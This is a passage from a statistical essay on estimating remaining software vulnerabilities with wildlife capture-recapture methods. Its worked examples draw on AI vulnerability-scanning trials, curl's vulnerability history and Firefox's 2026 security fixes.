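The Jolly–Seber model gives no population estimate for the newest release, and its estimates for earlier releases are too low when some flaws are harder to find than others. Both problems shrink if several teams search each release before anyone changes it. Pollock (1982) proposed this kind of plan for wildlife in *A Capture-Recapture Design Robust to Unequal Probability of Capture*. Ecologists now call it the robust design.

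### The robust design as a procedure

Pollock had outlined the idea a year earlier. Researchers analyse each short study with closed-population models, then pool its samples and use the Jolly–Seber model to estimate survival from one study to the next. In the field, this might mean trapping on several days in a row each month. For software, releases take the place of months:

1. The developers freeze a version, including its configuration and libraries. For an AI model, they also freeze its standing instructions and the tools it can use.
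2. Several teams or tools search the frozen version without sharing their finds.
3. An analyst matches the reports, discards those that describe no real flaw, and records which searches found each of the others.
4. The analyst estimates the number of flaws in this version from the overlap between its searches, using a closed-population model.
5. The developers release their fixes and note which logged flaws they fixed.
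6. They freeze the next version, and the teams search again.

Step 4 uses only repeat finds within one version, so repairs and new code between versions cannot distort the estimate. The estimate is ready as soon as the searches of that version end.

In the earlier example of four audits, we could not tell from the logs whether release 4 contained 0 or 282 undiscovered flaws. Suppose two teams had shared the fourth audit and worked separately. Each team finds 178 flaws, including 52 that both find, so together they find the same 304 flaws as the single audit did. The two-search formula estimates the total as 178 × 178 / 52, or about 609 flaws, when 608 were present.

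This estimate also supplies the other missing figures. The teams found 304 of about 608 flaws, a combined detection probability of 50%. They found 116 of the 290 logged flaws that were open after audit 3, so about 232 of those must still have been present, and survival was 232 / 290, or 0.8. Release 3 had 510 flaws after its repairs. About 408 of them survived, so about 200 of the 608 were new. *The 'robust' capture-recapture design allows components of recruitment to be estimated* (1993) lists as an advantage over Jolly–Seber models that the design gives population size, survival and recruitment for all periods of a study.

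With only two teams, the estimate still assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. An analyst who has three or more searches of the same version can use closed models that drop this assumption, such as the jackknife. The Jolly–Seber model is then needed only to estimate survival, and unequal detectability affects survival estimates much less than estimates of population size.

*The use of a robust capture-recapture design in small mammal population studies* (1984) tried the design on meadow voles in Maryland. There was strong evidence that some voles were easier to catch than others, and the Jolly–Seber model did not fit the data. The closed model the researchers chose always gave a higher population estimate than Jolly–Seber. The paper takes this as consistent with unequal catchability, but the comparison cannot show how close either set of estimates was to the true population size.

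### What the design costs

If developers wait for every search to finish before making repairs, a serious flaw found on the first day of a two-week search could stay open for two weeks longer than necessary. They can avoid most of this delay by having the teams search a saved copy while they continue to repair the live product. The teams must not see the patches, because they would then know where to look. The estimate is for the copy, so the analyst has to adjust it for repairs and new code before applying it to the live product.

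Keeping each team's findings secret from the others requires a coordinator who receives all the reports and passes urgent ones to the developers, but not to the other teams. Bug bounties discourage repeat reports because they usually pay only the first person to report a flaw. A company that wants repeat reports would have to pay for those too.

Keeping searches secret does not make them independent if they all tend to find the same flaws, as AI models do in the PROBE study. Nichols and colleagues recommend using completely different capture methods, since an animal that is easy to catch by one method may not be by another. Ornithologists have trapped and marked ducks for the first sample, then counted marked and unmarked ducks by sight for the second. A fuzzer and a human code review would be a similar pairing.

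Matching reports takes work even when there are few. *AI Experiment Notes*, from Japan's AI Safety Institute, describes a trial in which three AI models examined one program and reported 15, 13 and 13 issues. The first model's total was higher partly because it listed similar problems separately for each place or route where they occurred. If two of its 15 issues were such duplicates and matched nothing in another model's list, a two-search estimate using the raw counts would be about 15% too high.

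### How many repeat finds an estimate needs

The precision of a two-search estimate depends mainly on m, the number of repeat finds. When each search finds only a small share of the flaws, Chapman's variance formula reduces to a relative standard error of about 1/√m. Six repeat finds give an error of about 40%, 25 give 20%, and 100 give 10%. The rule is rough for very small counts, and for the frogs, with six repeat finds, Chapman's full formula gave 31%.

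If the searches find larger shares of the flaws, p1 and p2, the relative error is smaller:

√[(1 − p1)(1 − p2) / m]

The table applies this to a program with 200 flaws and two equally good searches.

| Share each search finds | Repeat finds (m) | 1/√m | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 71% | 64% |
| 20% | 8 | 35% | 28% |
| 30% | 18 | 24% | 16% |
| 50% | 50 | 14% | 7% |

Halving 1/√m requires four times as many repeat finds (m). Doubling the share of flaws that each search finds achieves this, because m grows with the square of that share. Two thorough searches are therefore much more useful than two quick ones.

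These percentages apply to the total, but a release decision usually depends on the undiscovered flaws, for which the relative error is larger. In release 4 of the audit example, the total of about 609 has a standard error of 58, or 10%. Of the flaws that nobody had logged before that release, each team finds 110, including 32 that both find and 78 that the other team misses. The number that neither finds is about 78 × 78 / 32, or 190, with a standard error of about 45, or 24%. Using only new finds also avoids inflating the overlap, because teams that have read the old log can easily find its flaws again.

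For closed models that allow some flaws to be easier to find than others, Pollock recommends about ten searches, each with an average detection probability of at least 10%, and warns that small studies may be little better than none. Ten searches at 10% would together find about 65% of the flaws if every flaw were equally easy to find.

### Three AI models on the same code

The test by the company Echo, whose low overlap Mitchell reported, resembles one round of the robust design. Echo announced the results in a press release, IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026). The three models, GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) and GLM-5.3 (Z.ai), raised 446 potential findings, which filtering reduced to the 121 distinct potential issues.

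Chao (1987), in *Estimating the Population Size for Capture-Recapture Data with Unequal Catchability*, derived a lower bound that suits data like these, in which most finds occur only once or twice. Let f1 be the number of flaws that exactly one search found and f2 the number that exactly two found. With many searches, at least f1² / (2 × f2) flaws remain undiscovered. With only three, the corresponding bound is

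f1² / (3 × f2)

To see why, suppose that each search finds any given flaw with probability p. The share of flaws that all three searches miss is (1 − p)³, the share that exactly one finds is 3p(1 − p)², and the share that exactly two find is 3p²(1 − p). Squaring the second share and dividing by three times the third gives the first. If p differs between flaws, the formula gives only a lower bound on the share that all three miss.

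In Echo's test, f1 was 100 and f2 was 20, so the bound on undiscovered issues is 100² / (3 × 20), or about 167. Adding the 121 that the models found gives 288. Chao's interval, adapted to three searches, runs from roughly 213 to 423 and accounts only for sampling error. The formula for many searches would have given 371, which is too high for three searches. Chao recommends at least five.

The bound holds on average, so a single estimate can exceed the true number. Chao applied the method to 14 sets of sightings of Edinburgh's 420 taxis. The estimates ranged from 253 to 691 and averaged 399, while the jackknife estimates averaged 285. In simulations with ten searches, the jackknife usually did better, so the better choice depends on the number of searches.

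Allowing for unequal detectability reduces the error but does not remove it. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that each search has a 60% chance of finding and another 100 that each search has a 10% chance of finding. Two searches give an estimate of about 132. Five searches find about 140 flaws, and the bound adjusted for five searches raises this to 162, still well below the true total of 200.

The formula also assumes that the searches are about equally good and do not specialise. If they differ, the overlap shrinks, and the supposed lower bound can exceed the true number of flaws even on average. Echo's models may well have differed. Smith (2026), in *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped*, quotes an Echo researcher about a flaw that only Mythos found. GLM-5.3 had never opened that part of the code, and GPT-5.6 Sol had looked at it while searching for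 a different kind of attack.

A larger problem is that many of the 121 issues may not be real flaws. Echo tried to exploit the 55 that the models had rated High or Critical. According to Smith, 13 of them did not work at all, and another 11 did less damage than the model had said. If the same share of all 121 issues were false, there would be about 29 false ones. The effect on the estimate depends on how many models reported them:

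| False issues | Found by one model | Found by two | Found by three | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 20 | 1 | 288 |
| 29, spread evenly | 76 | 15 | 1 | 220 |
| 29, each from one model | 71 | 20 | 1 | 176 |

False issues that only one model reports distort the estimate most, because the formula squares f1. Unconfirmed reports tend to vary between searches. Snyk (2026), a security company, had AI models scan the same code five times with the same instructions. Of the 161 distinct findings that matched nothing on its reference list, 80 appeared in only one of the five runs. Some of these may have been real flaws missing from the list, but an analyst should confirm such findings before counting them.

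Findings that several models agree on still need to be confirmed. All three of Echo's models agreed on eight findings before filtering, and filtering removed seven of them.

Echo also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells a product that runs several AI models to find vulnerabilities, and low overlap makes that product look more useful. One of the three competitors, GLM-5.3, wrote the exploits that Echo used for validation, so some of the 13 failures could be due to poor exploits. Echo has not named the projects because it is still disclosing the flaws to their maintainers, so outsiders cannot repeat the count. The 288 is therefore best treated as a worked example.

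Repeated searches seem affordable, since the three models' runs in the test cost about $355 in total. Confirming and matching the reports may therefore cost more than producing them.

### The chance that the next use meets an unseen flaw

The data from a frozen version can also show how often users will meet a flaw that nobody has seen. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas estimate this with the Good–Turing formula s/n, where n is the number of user encounters in a beta test and s is the number of flaws that came up exactly once.

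The formula comes from setting aside each encounter in turn and checking whether its flaw appears in the other n − 1. The flaw is missing from the others only if it came up exactly once, which is true of s of the n encounters. The fraction s/n therefore estimates the chance that the next encounter reveals a new flaw. This estimate is a little too high on average, because the next encounter follows n encounters instead of n − 1, so slightly less remains unseen.

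The estimate's meaning depends on what n counts. Suppose a beta test covers 10,000 uses, 200 of which trigger a flaw, and 30 flaws appear only once. Dividing 30 by 200 gives a 15% chance that the next *failure* comes from an unseen flaw, while dividing 30 by 10,000 gives a 0.3% chance that the next *use* triggers one. Developers usually need the second figure to decide whether to release, so they also have to count the uses without failures.

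The encounters must come from people using the product normally, and repeated encounters with the same flaw must stay in the data. On a bug list with one entry per flaw, s/n is 100%, so Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas suggest using automatic reports that record how many users each defect affects.

They describe s/n as an upper bound, but this is true only on average. They simulated a program with 20 equally common defects and compared s/n with the true chance of meeting an unseen one:

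| Encounters (n) | Average s/n | Average true chance | Samples in which s/n was high enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 89% |

With 25 encounters, the estimate was too low in nearly half the samples. A manager who wants a limit that is rarely too low has to add a margin to the estimate. A standard large-sample approximation gives s/n a standard error of √(s + 2d) / n, where d is the number of flaws that came up exactly twice. If d is 15 in the beta test above, the standard error is 0.08 percentage points, and the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 0.43% of uses.

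### What carries over to the next version

This limit applies only to the tested version. A successful repair can expose flaws that were out of reach, as with the login crash described earlier. If such a crash stopped one use in five, testers would see it many times, so it would add nothing to s. After the repair, those 20% of uses would continue into newly reachable code, where any of them might hit an unseen flaw.

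The old estimate can still limit the new risk if the developers know how much has changed. Let r be the chance that a use of the old version meets an unseen flaw, and let the new version behave differently on at most a share δ of uses. Any use that meets an unseen flaw in the new version falls into one of two groups:

- The two versions behave alike. The same failure would then have occurred in the old version, so these uses make up at most r of the total.
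- The two versions behave differently. These uses make up at most δ.

The new version's risk from unseen flaws is therefore at most r + δ, if people use both versions in the same way and the same known flaws count as seen. With r at 0.43%, a patch that changes behaviour in 0.5% of uses gives a limit of 0.93%. The login repair gives a limit of 20.43%, which is too high to be of much use.

Developers can estimate δ by recording the share of uses that run changed code. This usually overstates δ, because changed code often produces the same result as before. They can also replay a random sample of recorded uses on both versions. If 1,000 replays show no difference, δ is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Adding this to the 95% limit on r gives a total limit of 0.73% with at least 90% confidence.

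The limit grows with each patch. Ten patches that each change behaviour in 0.5% of uses could raise the risk by five percentage points, more than ten times the risk measured in the beta test. If the manager can accept a risk of only 1%, the second such patch takes the limit past that level, and the developers would need to run a new beta test or show that the patches changed less than they assumed. The number of flaws has no similar limit, because a patch to rarely used code can add any number of them.

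## Using version history to date when flaws were introduced

A developer who finds a flaw can often tell when it was introduced, because version-control systems such as Git store every change to the code, called a commit, with its date. Once developers have dated enough flaws, they can estimate how fast new ones enter and how long they last, even if no flaw has been found twice.

### Tracing a flaw to the change that introduced it

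curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over networks, has unusually complete records. Stenberg (2025), in *more views on curl vulnerabilities*, explains that for each confirmed vulnerability the project identifies the first release that contained it, the commit that introduced it and the commit that fixed it. Daniel Stenberg created curl and does much of this tracing by hand.

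Analysts dating thousands of flaws usually automate the work, starting from the fix. A program lists the lines that the fix changed or deleted and looks up the commit that last touched each of them. This can make a flaw seem more recent than it is, because that commit may only have re-indented the line. If an earlier repair was incomplete, the second repair edits lines that the first one added, so the program dates the flaw to the first repair, even though it is much older.

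Some fixes only add lines, such as a missing length check, so there is no old line to look up in the version history. According to *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, developers mostly remove vulnerabilities this way, by adding code that checks inputs. The study also found that vulnerabilities took at least four contributing commits on average, so a flaw may not have a single introduction date. A count of the flaws present at a given time should date each flaw from the commit that completed it.

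Bisection is a more reliable way to date a flaw. The analyst writes a test that triggers the flaw, runs it on a version halfway through the project's history, and keeps halving the range until only the commit that introduced the flaw is left. curl had 39,608 commits by September 2026, so bisecting its whole history would take about 16 tests. The method works only if the old versions still build and the flaw never temporarily disappeared after it first appeared.

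Even careful tracing by hand can misdate a flaw. In December 2024, Stenberg (2024) announced in *A twenty-five years old curl bug* that a vulnerability had been in curl for a record 9,039 days. The following month, after a lot of bisecting, the project found that the flaw had entered the code much later and withdrew the record.

An average over many flaws can be more accurate than any single date. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues relied on this in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022) to estimate lifetimes automatically in 11 open-source projects. But averaging only cancels errors that fall in both directions. If re-indented lines make many flaws look too young, a larger sample will not correct the bias.

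### The number of flaws as rate times lifetime

Suppose that λ flaws enter a program each year and each stays for L years on average. Over a long period of T years, λ × T flaws enter, and together they spend λ × T × L years in the program. Dividing by T gives the average number present at any moment:

flaws present = λ × L

With 30 new flaws a year and a mean lifetime of seven years, the program contains 30 × 7 = 210 flaws. This calculation uses Little's law from queueing theory, which holds no matter how unequal the lifetimes are. The formula λ/b in the discussion of patch streams is the special case in which searchers find every flaw at the same rate b, so the mean lifetime L is 1/b.

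In a steady state, as many flaws leave each year as enter. If developers fix flaws promptly and few disappear unnoticed, the number found per year gives λ, the rate at which flaws enter, and their mean age at discovery gives L, the mean time a flaw remains. Developers can calculate both from a project's list of dated vulnerabilities. If flaws have been entering faster than people find them, the number found per year is lower than λ, and the estimate of remaining flaws is too low.

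### What happens when search improves

Now suppose a new tool makes every flaw in this program four times as likely to be found in a given year. Finds jump from 30 to 120 a year at first, then fall back towards 30, as in the patch-stream example. The mean lifetime falls towards 7/4, or 1.75 years, and the number of flaws falls towards 30 × 1.75, or 52.5.

| Years since the improvement | Flaws present | Finds per year | Mean age of new finds (years) |
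|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 210 | 120 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 141 | 81 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 103 | 59 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 81 | 46 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 62 | 35 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 53 | 30 | 1.9 |

After one year, a third of the flaws are gone, but the mean age of newly found flaws has hardly changed because the tool removes old and young flaws at the same rate. The mean age falls only as newly introduced flaws make up a larger share of the total. The number of flaws found per year changes much sooner.

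### Is curl running out of vulnerabilities?

In April 2026, when AI tools were finding flaws in curl at a record pace, Stenberg (2026) proposed a test in *Approaching zero bugs?* for whether a project is running out of flaws. If the tools can find nearly all of them, they should soon find only recently introduced flaws, so the age of newly found flaws should fall towards zero. The rate of bugfixes should also drop. Neither had started to fall, and he concluded that curl was not close to zero bugs.

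The ages had been fairly stable for years. Stenberg (2021) gave an all-time average of more than 2,700 days, or about 7.4 years, in *fixed vulnerabilities were once created*. In July 2025, the average was about eight years and the median about six, after several years near seven. In May 2026, he reported an average of eight and a median of seven in *[Daniel's week] May 8, 2026*.

Stenberg was probably right that curl was not close, but the flat age curve is weak evidence for it. The wave of high-quality AI reports had begun only in March, and the table above shows that the mean age moves little in the first year even when flaws are disappearing quickly. His graph also averages over every vulnerability in curl's history, which makes it even slower to change. If the 188 vulnerabilities published by the end of April had an average age of eight years and the next 50 averaged only two, the overall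 average would still be 6.7 years. A graph of only each year's new finds would show a change earlier.

The vulnerabilities found in 2026 do not show a clear trend either. Stenberg, posting as bagder (2026), noted that four of the eight published in April had been in the code for more than 20 years. The next batches look younger. For the 21 most recent entries in curl's *CVEs* as of 2 September, the median time since the first affected release was about three and a half years, and eight were less than two years old. But at least four of October's 24 new vulnerabilities had been in releases for more than 16 years, according to curl's (2026) data for version 8.8.0. Joshua Rogers of the security company Aisle found at least six of the October flaws. With batches this small, the ages may depend on which part of the code one person was examining.

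The counts are easier to interpret. The table combines the April figures with figures from Stenberg (2026), *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, and his newsletters *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026* and *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*.

| curl release (2026) | Days since the previous release | Bugfixes | Bugfixes per day | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.20.0, 29 April | 49 | 282 | 5.8 | 8 |
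| 8.21.0, 24 June | 56 | 265 | 4.7 | 18 |
| 8.22.0, 2 September | 70 | 302 | 4.3 | 9 |
| 8.23.0, 14 October | 42 | – | – | 24 |
| 8.24.0, due 9 December | 56 | – | – | 19 pending |

Bugfixes per day fell between April and September, as they should under Stenberg's test if a project is nearing zero bugs. But the maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July to give themselves a rest, and in December Stenberg wrote that they were still merging bugfixes at a high rate. The number of fixes also depends on how much time the maintainers have, so it can level off while reports accumulate. On 5 December, another 25 low-severity findings from Anthropic's scanning project were on hold until after the release.

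In April, Stenberg expected close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026. The four releases from April to October alone came with 59 published vulnerabilities, and the 19 pending ones bring the total to 78.

These numbers allow a rough check of the steady-state formula. Between December 2024 and just before the April release, curl's list grew from 161 to 180 vulnerabilities, or about 14 a year. Multiplying that rate by a mean age of eight years gives an estimate of about 110 vulnerabilities in the code. The five releases in the table account for 78, or about 70% of that estimate, and the two latest are the largest. Unless discoveries drop sharply in 2027, the estimate was much too low.

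One possible reason is that curl was never in a steady state, and flaws had been entering faster than people found them. This is a common risk when few people are looking. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) examines the encryption library OpenSSL, where a burst of work after a security crisis led developers to find and fix 91 vulnerabilities by the end of 2016. It concludes that a small number of known vulnerabilities may reflect a lack of effort to find them.

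The other possible reason is that the project now counts more problems as vulnerabilities. Stenberg recalls that it used to fix many smaller ones quietly as ordinary bugs. Of the 21 latest entries up to September, 18 had the lowest severity rating, whereas almost half of all recorded vulnerabilities in July 2025 were rated medium. Counting milder flaws enlarges the population even if the code hasn't changed, so an analyst comparing 2026 with earlier years should first apply the same severity threshold to both.

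### Why recent code looks safer than it is

The curl project can count the known vulnerabilities in any past release. As of July 2025, a release from late 2013 had the most, with 87. Later releases have fewer, but Stenberg cautions that the counts for at least the latest six to ten years will probably change, because many flaws in recent code have not been found yet. If flaws last seven years on average and are found at a constant rate, only 13% of those introduced a year ago will have been found, compared with 63% of those introduced seven years ago.

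Survival analysis, the statistical study of how long things last, can correct for flaws that haven't been found yet. Medical researchers know which of their patients are still alive, but developers have no list of the flaws still hidden, so a flaw appears in their data only if someone has already found it. Statisticians call this right truncation. They use older groups of flaws, which searchers have had longer to find, to estimate how much the newer groups will grow.

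In this invented example, the analyst sorts flaws by the year they entered, and the data end in December 2025.

| Year introduced | Found in first year | Found in second year | Found in third year | Known so far | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 70 | 70 |
| 2024 | 40 | 20 | – | 60 | 70 |
| 2025 | 40 | – | – | 40 | 70 |

The known totals fall from 70 for the 2023 group to 40 for the 2025 group because there has been less time to find the newer flaws. In the 2023 and 2024 groups, the number of known flaws grew from 40 to 60 in the second year, and in the 2023 group it grew from 60 to 70 in the third. Applying the same growth to the 2025 group gives 40 × 60/40 × 70/60 = 70, so the developers introduced flaws at the same rate throughout.

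The figure of 70 covers only flaws that people find within three years. To include the rest, the analyst has to assume how the yearly count of discoveries continues after that. If it keeps halving, the total for each group is 80, but the data would look the same if each group had another thousand flaws that were almost impossible to find.

The correction also fails when search improves. Suppose 80 flaws enter each year, and searchers normally find half of those left in each year's group every year. In 2025, a better tool raises this share to three-quarters. Searchers then find 60 of the 2025 flaws in the first year, and the corrected figure for that group becomes about 122. A manager would conclude that the developers had become more careless, when only the search had changed. The same problem affects any estimate of how many flaws curl introduced recently that is based on flaws found in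 2026.

### The record from OpenBSD and other projects

One way to avoid the undercount is to follow only flaws that were present on a fixed date, since no flaws can join that group later. Ozment and Schechter (2006) did this for the operating system OpenBSD in *Milk or Wine*, revising an analysis Ozment had published the year before. They traced vulnerabilities through 15 versions over seven and a half years and found that 62% of those reported had been present at the start. They also found strong statistical evidence that reports of these old vulnerabilities became less frequent over time. The decline was slow, however, and the median lifetime of these vulnerabilities was at least 2.6 years.

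The decline in reports is better evidence of depletion than Rescorla had two years earlier, although such a decline can also mean that fewer people are looking. Ozment and Schechter counted between 0 and 0.033 reported vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code added in later versions, and warned that these densities would rise as people reported more.

*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the OpenBSD record to 1998–2020 and added Firefox for 2011–2020. Both systems became less vulnerable, but later developers did not necessarily write more secure code than earlier ones. In terms of λ × L, this would mean that the number of vulnerabilities can fall while λ does not, if people find and fix old ones faster.

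Vulnerability lifetimes vary widely between projects. Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated an average of four years across the 11 projects they studied, with about two years for Chromium and seven for OpenSSL. If each gained 30 vulnerabilities a year, Chromium would contain about 60 and OpenSSL about 210.

They also found that the average lifetime of fixed vulnerabilities has been rising, partly because the code itself is getting older. A flaw can't be older than the program it is in, so the age of newly found flaws tends to rise as a project matures, even if its searchers are as good as ever. This weakens Stenberg's test, because a flat age curve in an ageing project may hide some improvement, and a better tool can raise the curve for a while by finding old, hard-to-find flaws.

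### Continuous testing and young finds

The age test can also suggest too early that few old flaws remain. Many projects run fuzzers continuously, so that each new version gets tested soon after developers change the code. A fuzzer that has run on the same code for years has already found most of the flaws it can reach there, so its later finds should be mostly regressions, which are faults that a recent change introduced into something that used to work. BigSleep should also find young flaws, because it reviews new code in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

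Suppose that 30 flaws enter a program each year, and a fuzzer can reach only 25 of them, finding each after a month on average. The mean age of the flaws it finds will be one month, which looks excellent on Stenberg's graph. Only about two reachable flaws are present at any time, but the unreachable ones accumulate at five a year, so after ten years the program contains about 52 flaws.

Something like this seems to have happened in curl. By the end of 2024, Google's OSS-Fuzz service had been fuzzing it continuously for six or seven years, yet other searchers later found flaws more than 20 years old. More generally, *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* found that introducing fuzzers did not significantly shorten the lifetimes of memory-related vulnerabilities, which fuzzers are best at finding. The age test is therefore more informative when the flaws were found by several methods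 that cover old code as well as new.

### Repairs that fail or add flaws

About 7% of security fixes in open-source projects fail to remove the vulnerability completely, and nearly 5% harm the software in some other way. These rates have only a modest effect on the number of flaws present. In the program that settled at 52.5 flaws after its search improved, the mean lifetime rises from 1.75 years to 1.88 if 7% of repairs leave the flaw in place. If another 5% each add a new flaw, slightly more flaws enter each year, and the two effects together raise the number of flaws to about 60. The 5% probably add fewer flaws than this assumes, because many harmful fixes break a feature without creating a vulnerability.

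AI-written patches could have a larger effect. Stenberg says the new tools sometimes suggest incomplete or buggy fixes, and Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet found the same with their six complex vulnerabilities. If half of all repairs left the flaw in place, the mean lifetime in the example would double to 3.5 years and the program would settle at 105 flaws. However, six difficult cases are weak evidence of the failure rate for ordinary flaws. Careful review can also stop many bad patches before they ship, and curl's maintainers still approve every contribution by hand.

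A failed repair also distorts the dates. When a developer closes the ticket, the log records an end date for a flaw that is still there. If someone later reports the flaw again and automatic tracing attributes it to the failed repair, the log dates the flaw from that repair instead of from when it was first introduced. Both errors shorten the apparent mean lifetime, so the estimate of flaws present is too low. Retesting after each repair prevents many of these errors.

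For most projects, new features probably matter more than bad repairs. Leverett, Rhode and Wedgbury (2020) warn in *Vulnerability Forecasting* that fixes may have little value when a team changes its code so quickly that it adds vulnerabilities faster than it removes them. The formula gives the increase in search speed needed to compensate. If AI coding tools let the developers in the example write four times as much code with the same density of flaws, they would introduce 120 flaws each year. With a mean lifetime of 1.75 years, the program would again contain 210 flaws, as many as before the search improved.

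## Flaws that are hard to find and searches that improve

Some flaws crash a program on the first test, while others appear only after an unlikely series of events. This difference usually makes capture–recapture estimates too low. When a better tool finds flaws that earlier searches missed, the code can seem to have gained many new ones, even if nobody has changed it.

### How easy flaws lower the estimate

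Suppose a program has 100 easy flaws, each with a 0.6 chance of being found in a search, and 400 hard ones, each with a 0.05 chance. A first search finds 60 easy flaws and 20 hard ones, or 80 in all. An independent second search also finds 80. Both searches find 36 of the same easy flaws and one of the same hard flaws, so the two-search formula gives an estimate of 80 × 80 / 37, or about 173 flaws, although the program has 500.

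The second search found 37 of the 80 logged flaws, or 46%, and the formula uses this as the search's detection probability for all flaws. But three-quarters of the logged flaws are easy to find, compared with a fifth of all flaws in the program. The search found 80 of the program's 500 flaws, or 16%.

If each flaw has the same detection probability in both searches, the estimate tends to

N / (1 + CV²)

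where CV is the standard deviation of the detection probabilities divided by their mean. Here the mean is 0.16 and the standard deviation 0.22, so CV² is 1.89 and the estimate is 500 / 2.89, or 173. A program with 173 equally detectable flaws would give the same three counts on average, so two searches cannot reveal the problem.

Doubling the length of both searches would raise the estimate only to about 203, because the searches would still find mostly easy flaws in the extra time. If both searches instead used a better tool that found each hard flaw with probability 0.3, the estimate would rise to 450.

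### A better tool and an apparent wave of new flaws

In practice, the better tool usually arrives partway through. The first two searches logged 123 different flaws, so an estimate of 173 implies that 50 are left. A third search then uses the new tool on the same code and finds 180 flaws, 60 easy and 120 hard. About 62 of these are already on the log. The other 118 are new, more than twice the 50 that the estimate implied were left.

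Comparing the third search with the log gives 123 × 180 / 62, or about 357 flaws. A manager who sees the estimate rise from 173 to 357 may well blame the developers, although the program had 500 flaws all along. The new estimate is still too low, since it implies that 116 flaws are undiscovered when the true number is 259.

Running the old tool alongside the new one helps to tell the two explanations apart. On unchanged code, a third search with the old tool would find about 80 flaws, 28 of them not found before. If 200 flaws with the same mix of easy and hard had entered the code, it would find about 112, 60 of them not found before. A jump in findings that appears only with the new tool suggests that the search has improved.

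### What happens to Jolly–Seber estimates

Simulations in *The Effects of Unequal Catchability on Jolly–Seber Estimates* (Carothers, 1973) show that unequal detectability lowers Jolly–Seber population estimates much more than it distorts survival estimates. The formula for M, the number of logged flaws still present, assumes that the logged flaws a search missed are as easy to find as those it found. The missed ones are mostly harder to find, so M comes out too low, and so does the population estimate, N, which is calculated from it. Logged flaws are also easier to find than the rest, which lowers N further. The survival estimate is a ratio of two estimates based on M, so much of the error cancels.

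The table gives the model's results for four searches of the program with 500 flaws, assuming no repairs and no new code. The counts are again averages.

| Estimate | True value | Old tool throughout | New tool in searches 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws at search 2 | 500 | 153 | 165 |
| Flaws at search 3 | 500 | 153 | 385 |
| Survival from search 2 to search 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 1.11 |
| New flaws between searches 2 and 3 | 0 | 18 | 201 |

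When the old tool is used throughout, the population estimate is 69% too low, while the survival estimate is only 12% too low. The model also produces an estimate of 18 new flaws, which replace those wrongly counted as gone. Both population estimates are 153, so the trend is correct.

With the new tool, the trend is wrong too, because the model estimates about 200 new flaws in code that nobody changed. An analyst therefore cannot rely on an open-population model to tell new flaws from better search. The survival estimate above one is a warning sign, as is the estimate of M at search 3, which is 133 although the log contains only 123 flaws. Software that resets survival to one would hide the first warning and raise the estimate of new flaws to 220.

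Pledger, Pollock and Norris developed versions of the open models that allow for unequal detectability, for Cormack–Jolly–Seber in 2003 and for Jolly–Seber in 2010. They assume that the population consists of a few groups with different detection probabilities. Nobody knows which group an animal belongs to, so the probability of each capture history is a weighted average over the groups. With an easy group that makes up a share π of all flaws, this is

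Pr(history) = π × Pr(history if easy) + (1 − π) × Pr(history if hard)

Such a model suits the example, which has exactly two groups. It has four unknowns (the total, π and two detection probabilities) even when the set of flaws and the tool stay the same, so it needs at least four searches.

It also needs a lot of data about the hard group. Suppose the program had 3,500 hard flaws with a detection probability of 0.005 instead of 400 with a probability of 0.05. In either case, four searches would find about 69 hard flaws exactly once. They would find about five of the 400 exactly twice, but only one or none of the 3,500. The easy group adds about 35 flaws found twice, and that number varies by about five by chance. It would therefore be hard to tell from the data whether the program had 500 flaws or 3,600.

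### What goodness-of-fit tests detect

A goodness-of-fit test checks whether the data are consistent with the model's assumptions. One standard test for open models divides the flaws found in one search into those found before and those found for the first time. If all flaws are alike, later searches should find the same share of each group.

With the old tool, search 2 finds 37 flaws that were already logged and 43 that were not. Searches 3 and 4 find 82% of the logged flaws again, but only 51% of the others. This difference gives a chi-square statistic of about 8.3, well above the usual threshold of 3.8, so the test would probably detect the problem. With a tenth as many flaws, the statistic would be about 0.8 and the test would probably miss the problem.

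A failed test doesn't identify the cause. Developers who quietly fix new finds sooner than old ones would produce the same pattern. When the new tool is first used in search 3, search 4 again finds 54% of the flaws that search 3 and earlier searches had both found, and 32% of those found for the first time in search 3. Hard-to-find flaws would explain this whether they had always been there or had just entered the system.

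Passing the goodness-of-fit test is even less informative. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that each search finds with probability 0.6, and 1,000 that this kind of search cannot find. Two searches find 60 flaws each, with 36 in common, which gives an estimate of 100 flaws in total. Later searches of the same kind give the same estimate, and the data fit the model perfectly. The 1,000 flaws are never recorded, so adding or removing them changes none of the counts, and no goodness-of-fit test or mixture model can reveal them. Evidence about them has to come from a different kind of search.

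### Firefox's security fixes in 2025 and 2026

Firefox shows how hard it is to interpret a sudden rise in the number of flaws found. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, the browser received 20 to 30 security fixes a month in 2025, 60 to 70 in February and March 2026, and 423 in April.

Of the 423 April fixes, 271 were for flaws that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found and Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Outsiders reported another 41. Mozilla found the remaining 111 internally and divides them roughly into thirds: flaws that Mythos Preview found but other releases fixed, flaws found by other AI models, and flaws found by other techniques such as fuzzing. Mythos Preview therefore found about 308 of the 423.

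Counts for three autumn releases come from Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026), 窓の杜's *Mozilla、「Firefox 160」を正式リリース* (2026) and OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 161* (2026). The releases came two weeks apart.

| Period or release | Security fixes | Fixes per day |
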